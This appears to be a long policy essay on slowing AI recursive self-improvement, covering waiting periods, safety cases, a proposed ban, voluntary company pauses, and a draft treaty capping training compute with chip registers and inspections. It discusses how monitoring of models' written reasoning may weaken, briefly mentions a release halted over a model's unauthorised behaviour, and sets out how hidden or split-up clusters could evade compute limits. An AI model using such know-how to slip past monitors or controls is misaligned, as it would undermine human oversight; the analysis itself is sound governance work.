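Howard's rule in effect imposes a waiting period no longer than the gap between the leading laboratory and the runner-up. If the leader is four months ahead, the runner-up may still use its own best model, which is about as good as the leader's was four months ago. The best model available for frontier research is therefore never more than about four months behind the best in existence. If two laboratories are level, the gap is close to zero and the rule does almost nothing to slow them. Applying the rule would also require someone to rank unreleased models.

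A cap on the growth of capability would avoid the leak through older models. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an agreement to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Such a cap would count every improvement, whether it came from a new model, an old one, a person or more chips. But it needs a meaningful measure of a year's growth, and a company can't be sure how capable a model is until it has trained it. The company would have to stop training early if tests showed the model was about to exceed the cap.

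OpenAI's more recent proposal calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, but sets no yearly rate. The limits could change as safety techniques improve. The proposal also calls for proof of sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor a model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that monitoring is getting harder. Researchers now read the reasoning that models write out, but more advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it down. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI set no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

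### Should a company have to prove safety first?

Amodei's and OpenAI's thresholds resemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a popular version. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, development stops until the company addresses their concerns.

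The resulting delay could be zero if the auditors accept the first argument, or last for years if nobody can produce a good one. This is attractive in principle, because a fixed 90-day wait ends whether or not anyone has learned anything.

Westover, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, thinks the condition would apply too late. A company can create danger before it deploys a model, for instance if someone steals its research methods. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. Amodei's version partly meets this objection because his tests and thresholds would also cover training and internal use, though stolen research methods would still be a danger.

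Westover's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement without a principled basis while companies pressed them to say yes. Dangerous work could then continue with the auditors' approval. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments and audits but has a similar worry. He can't see how to write the requirements so that an unwilling company would find them hard to game.

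If Westover is right, a strict auditor would reject every safety case for a sufficiently capable model, and the condition would amount to an indefinite pause. A lenient auditor would cause no delay. A minimum wait combined with a safety case seems better than either alone, because the wait still applies when the auditors are lenient. But the combination guarantees only the small delays worked out above.

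Some of the people who build AI systems want better tools for pacing before they settle on a rule. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop these technical and governance tools. Fist and Khan separate the question of whether recursive self-improvement justifies a slowdown from that of which policies to adopt. This seems sensible, since someone can think a slowdown is justified and still doubt that any of the available rules would produce one.

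### A ban, and the votes to pass one

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. It would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

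A regulator can't test for superintelligence until someone has built it, so a permanent ban needs an earlier trigger, such as a limit on training or on the use of AI in research. The temporary pause would provide one at first. After that, the ban's effect would depend on what the new regulations prohibited. If companies obeyed the pause, it would delay American work on full RSI for as long as it lasted, minus any time they later made up with saved ideas and new chips.

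Either proposal would have trouble becoming law soon. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House after the November 2026 elections. A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat agreed. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even with every Democrat, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks this would be pretty hard at today's level of concern, or would require watering down the rules until they weren't especially useful. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they train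 more powerful ones.

The government can also act without a new law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two cases from June 2026. The Commerce Department, citing national security, invoked export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off access to its latest models. The White House also reportedly urged OpenAI to restrict its next release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government can therefore move quickly, but these restrictions applied to access and release, not to research inside a company. A restriction that officials can negotiate away in private is also a poor basis for a delay of a year or two.

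### Is the wait too short?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait almost absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone catastrophe by 84 days. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In that comparison, Amodei seemed to propose slowing to 50 km/h. Häggström now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure, and that the driver should stop.

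His calculation favors Anthropic, as he says, because it assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits and that six generations remain. In the example above, where older models kept working, the delay was 46 days.

Amodei presents Anthropic's 14-day wait as a first step. He wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for everyone, which an agency could extend. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety non-profit CivAI, considers even the longer waits "too fast". Common Dreams quotes his view that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table supports him on this point, since a 90-day wait postpones acceleration without preventing it.

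The agency's power to extend the waiting period is therefore more important than the initial length Congress sets. If each generation of models took a few weeks, a 90-day wait would be a serious obstacle at first, but an agency that wanted a delay of years would have to keep lengthening the wait as models improved. To do this, it would need to know how fast unreleased models were advancing.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its rivals have to do the same. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that outcome. Whether a company that stops alone just gives others the lead is a separate question that depends on what those others would do.

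### Who would control the regulator?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticizes the plan from the opposite side. Freedom Bunker reports that he says Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and shut others out. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control.

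Anthropic's lobbying gives critics some grounds for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company promoted in Washington in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could go to court to stop a model, and only if the model posed an imminent danger of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above a billion dollars. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a legal research organisation, liked much of the November essay but said that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong safety laws in practice, though he said he would love to be wrong.

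Amodei's outline contains some protection against regulatory capture. The rules would exempt companies far from the frontier, and states could adopt stronger rules. Companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, so a friendly regulator couldn't shield them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with leaving state law and liability in place. But Tech Trenches notes that a new company that reached the frontier would still have to pay for tests and evaluators from a much smaller budget.

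The danger of capture also varies between rules, and a simple rule is probably harder to corrupt, though cruder. In a safety-case system, almost everything depends on whether officials find an argument convincing. If Congress wrote a 90-day minimum into law, a captured agency might refuse to extend it or interpret "significantly greater capabilities" too narrowly, but it couldn't approve a model on day ten.

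### What companies have done on their own

Until a law passes, any delay depends on the companies, and voluntary restraint has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month halt to AI development, but the pace of frontier development hardly changed, according to *What's Happening Now*.

Anthropic once had a more specific commitment, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is when pausing would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

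OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks over the summer, then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls "a real competitive cost". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Brockman said OpenAI had put a quarter of its production engineering projects on hold so that engineers could work on security. OpenAI has good reasons to care about security after the Hugging Face attack, but it has not published an estimate of how much these measures will delay its next models.

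In its latest measure, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the work on security and alignment isn't satisfactory by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety and security, in addition to the dozens who moved earlier.

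Amodei acknowledges in a footnote, though, that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If they made up for a third of it, a six-week delay would shrink to four weeks.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to its top models. Keeping a model from customers may cost revenue, but it doesn't stop a company's own researchers from using it. Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. That delay matters more for recursive self-improvement, but its length is not public.

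Nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates. Tech Trenches objects that the company is the only source for both the original schedule and the delay, and that it alone decides when the work is good enough. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something. The company's share prospectus, filed in October, had already said that it would delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Others suspect that Anthropic missed its schedule and presented this as a deliberate delay, which the prospectus doesn't rule out.

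### A company's delay and the frontier's delay

While Anthropic waited, other companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from Google between mid-October and November 18. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. On November 4 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another index. Constantin writes that, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap. These releases suggest that the other companies had not stopped. They aren't evidence that anyone sped up to take advantage of Anthropic's delay, because the companies had begun work on these models well before Anthropic announced it.

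If one company loses six weeks, full RSI may be delayed by less than that. Suppose Anthropic would have reached full RSI first and its nearest rival 60 days later. If Anthropic loses 42 days, full RSI arrives 42 days later. If it loses 90, the rival gets there first and the delay is only 60 days. If the rival was already ahead, Anthropic's pause causes no delay. One company's pause can therefore delay full RSI by no more than that company's lead, unless the pause also slows the others.

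Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On these figures, even the leading American company could delay full RSI by only a few months if it stopped alone. A law that stopped all the American companies could delay it by perhaps 6 to 12 months, if Chinese developers kept their present pace.

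An American slowdown might slow China too. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American companies. If Chinese progress depends on stolen models, or on copying published American methods, the delay could last longer than the present gap between the two countries. Better security would strengthen this effect, and Anthropic is using its six weeks partly to make its models harder to steal.

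Rivals can also copy a company's restraint. Amodei argues that good practices at one company help it recruit, which pushes rivals to adopt them. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz observes that neither company has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Copying a 90-day wait would be a much bigger sacrifice for a rival than admitting evaluators, and Anthropic has so far gone no further than 14 days.

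## Could a slowdown be agreed and enforced between countries?

A company or country that stops alone can delay full RSI by little more than its lead, so a longer delay needs several countries to stop. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

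Anthropic thinks even detection, a lower standard than verification, is much harder for AI than for other technologies. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and AI chips have many legitimate uses. Anthropic cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doesn't think AI developers have that long.

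### Requests for a way to slow down

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of American AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. When the letter came out in July, Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

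In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission made a broader request in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

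Twenty-two countries have called for international oversight of AI, but the organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The call is not binding, and according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

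The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit the use of RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, according to *Statement* (Brakel, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the leaders' call. If companies complied, this would delay RSI, which neither the letter nor the leaders' call would do by itself. But a government with no way to check on companies abroad would have to trust that other governments were applying the same pressure.

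### A treaty that counts chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the advance towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty would measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform.

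Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the coalition. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to report the run in advance, with its code and data, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, although the coalition could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers would have to go back to smaller runs. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would stop them from training a large existing model much further.

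Limits on chips would back up the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, breaking the ban with a run of 10^24 FLOP would take nearly two years on the largest cluster that could legally go undeclared.

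Governments would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. After that, they would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

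Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms let developers do more with whatever compute remains legal. Any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence of banned research. The coalition would start by restricting exports of chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then disrupt the project by other means.

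### How a compute cap wears away

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100 times the cap today. After one year it would take 33 times the cap, after two years 11 times, after three years 3.7 times, and after about 4.2 years it would fit under the cap. In general, if the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run that needs *n* times the cap fits under it after

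years = ln(*n*) / ln(*r*)

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a run at 10 times the cap fits | Years until a run at 100 times the cap fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The coalition could lower the cap to keep up with algorithmic progress, but not for long. After 4.2 years of threefold annual progress, the ban would have to start at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week without anyone's approval. The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to fall, to a single H100 after about two and a half years and eventually to an ordinary home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

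Lowering the cap would also take repeated political agreement. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. A government that wanted to weaken the treaty could withhold approval while algorithms improved.

Limits on research would slow this erosion. If they cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the run at 100 times the cap would take more than 11 years to fit under it. A single discovery could undo much of that delay. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' normal progress. The cap itself may also slow the improvement of algorithms, because every legal run under the treaty would be fairly small. Gundlach and colleagues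 estimated the same 1.5-fold yearly improvement for small models.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, where Westover works, published a different design in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 by following "Plan A". Without the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in the scenario. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan but doesn't predict that governments will follow it.

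*「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia, gives a timeline in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models for a time, while companies continue to run existing ones. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. The consortium keeps AI at about the level of the best human experts until 2039. During the last four of those years, researchers perfect ways to train honest models and verify that they are safe. The consortium loosens the limits from 2040.

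Plan A therefore caps what models can do, whereas MIRI's draft caps the compute that goes into them. A capability cap doesn't weaken as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues would have preferred one. They chose compute because nobody can be sure of a model's ability before training it, a problem that also affects a cap on yearly growth. For the same reason, developers under Plan A would have to approach the limit in small steps.

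To enforce the agreement, rival powers would install monitoring devices in each other's data centres and accept an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the agreement could expect to lose the chips it needed to benefit from breaking it. The threat works only if the other side detects the violation in time. Inspectors who discover a year-long project after two months can stop it, but they may be too late if recursive self-improvement on existing chips takes only a few weeks.

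Both governments also need to know how the consortium makes decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all use of compute but provides no decision procedures. Someone has to decide when a model has reached the cap, or whether alignment research has progressed enough to raise it. MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to agree to new decisions, so either can keep the restrictions in place but can also block a necessary change.

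### Finding the chips and watching what they do

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. A data centre with the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites equivalent to as few as about 10,000 H100s. To find smaller sites, each government would have to search its own territory under foreign inspectors' supervision, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with people who build data centres.

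New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty with China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

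Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. The simplest check is that they are switched off. If they stay in use, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference (running a model that already exists). For now, this probably requires people with continuing physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would allow fewer visits. In 2024, Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that versions robust enough for use between rival states would take two to five years to develop, though weaker ones might take only months. Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate and knew of no significant progress since then.

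| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Large data centres | Usable now |
| Chip register | Who holds which chips, and where | Possible now, if governments agree to it |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips are present, switched off or training a model | Possible now, if governments grant access |
| Monitoring built into chips | What the chips are computing | Two to five years for robust versions |
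| Separate devices attached to chips | What the chips are computing | Many still need building and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Possible now, with legal protection |

Inspectors would have to use interviews and whistleblowers to learn about research that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so a government could plausibly keep in touch with most of them. But an engineer who exposes a secret state project in China probably takes a much greater risk than one who exposes an American company. Whistleblowers may therefore reveal the least where foreign governments find it hardest to inspect.

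Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable approaches to verifying international agreements and argues that research now could make later verification cheaper and less of a security risk. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the American government to speed up work on verification technology, although they aren't certain that pacing AI does more good than harm. Starting early seems sensible, since the hardware takes years to develop and governments don't have to use it. If Todd is right that Claude could plausibly do nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, the most robust hardware will arrive too late for the start of an agreement, and countries would have to rely on inspectors in data centres at first.

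### Why research is harder to police than training

A large training run uses thousands of chips in one place, but much of the research behind RSI doesn't. In the April demonstration, Anthropic measured how far researchers could close the gap between a weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent in a week, while Claude's agents closed 97 percent using about $18,000 worth of compute, a project too small for satellites to detect.

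Under MIRI's draft treaty, someone could buy 100 clusters of 16 H100s for about $50 million and put them in 100 separate buildings. If each cluster ran one experiment a week, using just under 10^22 FLOP, together they would run more than 5,000 a year without exceeding any limit on training. Using the clusters for banned research would still break the treaty, and the purchase of 1,600 chips might attract attention. But inspectors couldn't detect the project from the compute limits alone, so they would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence.

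Small experiments may not be enough to drive recursive self-improvement. Anthropic acknowledged that the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Researchers haven't settled whether most improvements need testing at large scale. If they do, a compute cap will restrict the research that matters most.

Inspectors would also struggle to distinguish AI research from other uses of AI. A model runs inference both when it designs an experiment and when it answers a customer's question. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before anyone trained models that could do a substantial part of AI research, because a treaty would then have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspection. Since they published the draft in November 2025, Claude has taken over a growing share of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would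 probably need some of those controls. Plan A would need them throughout the 2030s, since models at the level of the best human experts could presumably do AI research.

Ideas are even harder to control than chips, because two companies can use the same algorithm at the same time, and a researcher who changes jobs can take it along. Inspection may also spread ideas, since MIRI's draft agreement would have American and Chinese inspectors read the code for the other country's larger training runs. The approved list limits this problem, because the code should contain only methods the coalition already knows.

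Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research so that fewer dangerous ideas appear, while Plan A would make all of it public so that no company could hide a breakthrough and outsiders could check how companies train their models. Publication removes much of the reason to spy on rivals, but it also gives the best algorithms to any covert project. Enforceable restrictions seem the better choice for a treaty that relies on a compute cap, because published improvements would more quickly increase what developers can do within the cap.

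### Hidden data centres and close rivals

A secret facility wouldn't have to be very large to defeat the treaty. A site with 10,000 H100s would be close to the smallest that intelligence services could probably find. Based on the draft's estimate of what 16 H100s can do in a week, that site could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP a week, which is six times the ban's threshold, and more than 300 times the threshold in a year.

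Defenders reply that a government would first have to get the chips, which would cost about $300 million at 2025 prices. If inspectors track new chips from the factory, a covert project has to rely mostly on chips bought before tracking began. Plan A considers a secret Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam and concludes that it would probably fail.

The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that chips tracked from the factory would soon outnumber the rest. Scher and colleagues still insist on finding the older chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. A government that expected a treaty could start hiding chips during negotiations, well before the 120 days began, and nobody knows how many it could keep off the register.

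Even if the United States and China both kept the agreement, other developers would eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this would take a couple of years without global enforcement, but they expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

Models with public weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are another problem, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. MIRI's draft assumes that people will keep using these models and aims only to prevent large modifications.

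Critics often cite the narrow gap between American and Chinese models as a reason not to slow down. Fist and colleagues want the United States to widen it, which would give Americans more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But a freeze would keep China in second place, and the further behind it is, the less it may want to sign one. The narrow gap makes a pause by the United States alone less useful, but it could make an agreement on equal terms easier to reach.

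### Would governments sign?

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that Plan A treats the United States as if a president could decide everything. In the plan, an alarmed president quickly takes charge of the laboratories, reorganises the country's computing infrastructure and commits the country to a decade-long international regime. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, and the courts would hear the owners' claims. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed.

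A formal treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and President Trump's opposition to binding AI regulation would be an obstacle here too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and they propose starting with less demanding measures.

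Other critics fear the monitoring itself. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to people who called Plan A's chip tracking a "global panopticon". It argues that if both governments know where all the chips are, neither has to trust the other, because neither can defect. The surveillance objection seems weak against a register of half-million-dollar clusters. It is stronger against restrictions on research, which would require governments to question scientists about their work. It would be stronger still if better algorithms eventually meant the limits had to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such powers, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power more.

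The American and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that senior leaders from both countries met on September 20 and pledged further talks on AI safety. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met later that week, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios and Reuters. China's statement calls the dialogue an AI dialogue.

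MIRI's staged plan also begins with transparency and confidence-building, so the channel could be a first step towards a treaty. If each government would hold back as long as the other did, as in a Stag Hunt, good information might be most of what they need. But a channel for reporting incidents doesn't let either side look for violations the other prefers not to report. To meet Anthropic's conditions, the two governments would have to exchange chip registers and admit each other's inspectors.

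## Is there a stable state in which superintelligence is never built?

Even if the United States and China signed a treaty and admitted each other's inspectors, they and every later government would have to keep the agreement in force. Many people doubt that governments could do this forever. They conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, will eventually arrive, and that delay can change only the date.

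Their claim is that no stable state exists without superintelligence. A stable state is an arrangement of the world that lasts, either because people correct whatever disturbs it or because nobody who could end it wants to. The argument has four premises:

- Building superintelligence remains possible and becomes cheaper.
- Someone always gains by building it.
- No restraint holds for ever against gains of that size.
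- Once someone has built it, nobody can undo the step.

If all of these are true, every future ends in superintelligence or in a collapse that prevents it. The best-known writers on the subject each made part of this argument, but none drew the full conclusion.

### Where the argument comes from

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". By the Singularity he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and people's old models of the world stop working. He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

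Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity could not happen. He cited thinkers who doubted that machines could have minds, and researchers who suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed. If those researchers were right, the hardware of the time might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain. Progress in hardware would then level off, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Vinge imagined this as a golden age, but also an end of progress. It would be a stable state without superintelligence. He also thought that even if people couldn't prevent the Singularity, they could influence how it went, because they would set the initial conditions.

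In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He called this "relinquishment". He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could copy themselves and because people would need only knowledge to misuse them. He considered escaping into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both and saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative.

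Joy accepted much of the case that restraint is hopeless. He wrote that people can copy ideas freely and can't take them back, and that a race is very hard to end once it begins. But he thought there was still time to avoid one. He expected checking that others had given up a technology to be difficult but possible, with the difficulty depending on how closely the forbidden work resembled legitimate work.

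The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He argued that if governments abandoned whole fields, the work would go underground, and terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. He also thought that closing one programme couldn't stop nanotechnology, because it came from countless projects that made things smaller for different reasons.

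But Kurzweil supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build anything able to replicate itself in the natural environment. He said his disagreement with Joy was about how broad a ban should be. A ban on superintelligence is much narrower than a ban on AI, so Kurzweil's objections to broad bans don't automatically apply. However, research towards superintelligence looks a lot like other AI research, so by Joy's test the ban would be hard to check.

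In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom stated the idea of inevitability more carefully. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Funding decisions can change the order in which technologies are developed, but a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough.

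Bostrom explains that the conjecture could be false, either because some possible technology is too hard to develop however long people try, or because people never develop something they could have, even though other research continues. He also says that people may obtain a capability and never use it, so the conjecture is compatible with a world where people know how to build superintelligence and choose not to. A world that successfully banned even the research would be a counterexample, so anyone who cites the conjecture as proof that such a ban must fail is already assuming that it will.

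In the same paper, Bostrom asks whether humanity could decide to stop at some level of technology, and finds four difficulties. Enough people would have to become unwilling to go further. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. And the means of achieving all this, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, might themselves change human life too deeply for the result to count as a plateau. He concludes that a permanent plateau is relatively unlikely. But he was considering a halt to every technology that could transform the human condition, including biotechnology, and stopping only one of them should be easier.

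### The arithmetic of "sooner or later"

The claim that every restraint eventually fails has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose a restraint has the same probability *h* of failing in each year. It then survives *t* years with probability

(1 − *h*)^*t*

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
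| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If *h*, the yearly chance that the restraint fails, stays fixed at any value above zero, the chance that the restraint survives approaches zero over time. But *h* may fall, perhaps because inspectors improve and people get used to the ban. If it starts at 5 percent and halves every ten years, the chance that the restraint never fails is about 47 percent. If it starts at 1 percent and halves at the same rate, the chance is about 86 percent.

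If *h* falls more slowly, the restraint may still be certain to fail eventually. Suppose *h* starts at 5 percent again, but the first halving takes 20 years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. The restraint then has a 16 percent chance of lasting a century, but no chance of lasting for ever. A restraint has some chance of lasting for ever only if the failure probabilities for all future years add up to a finite number, and here the sum grows without limit. When *h* starts at 5 percent and halves every ten years, the sum is about 0.75.

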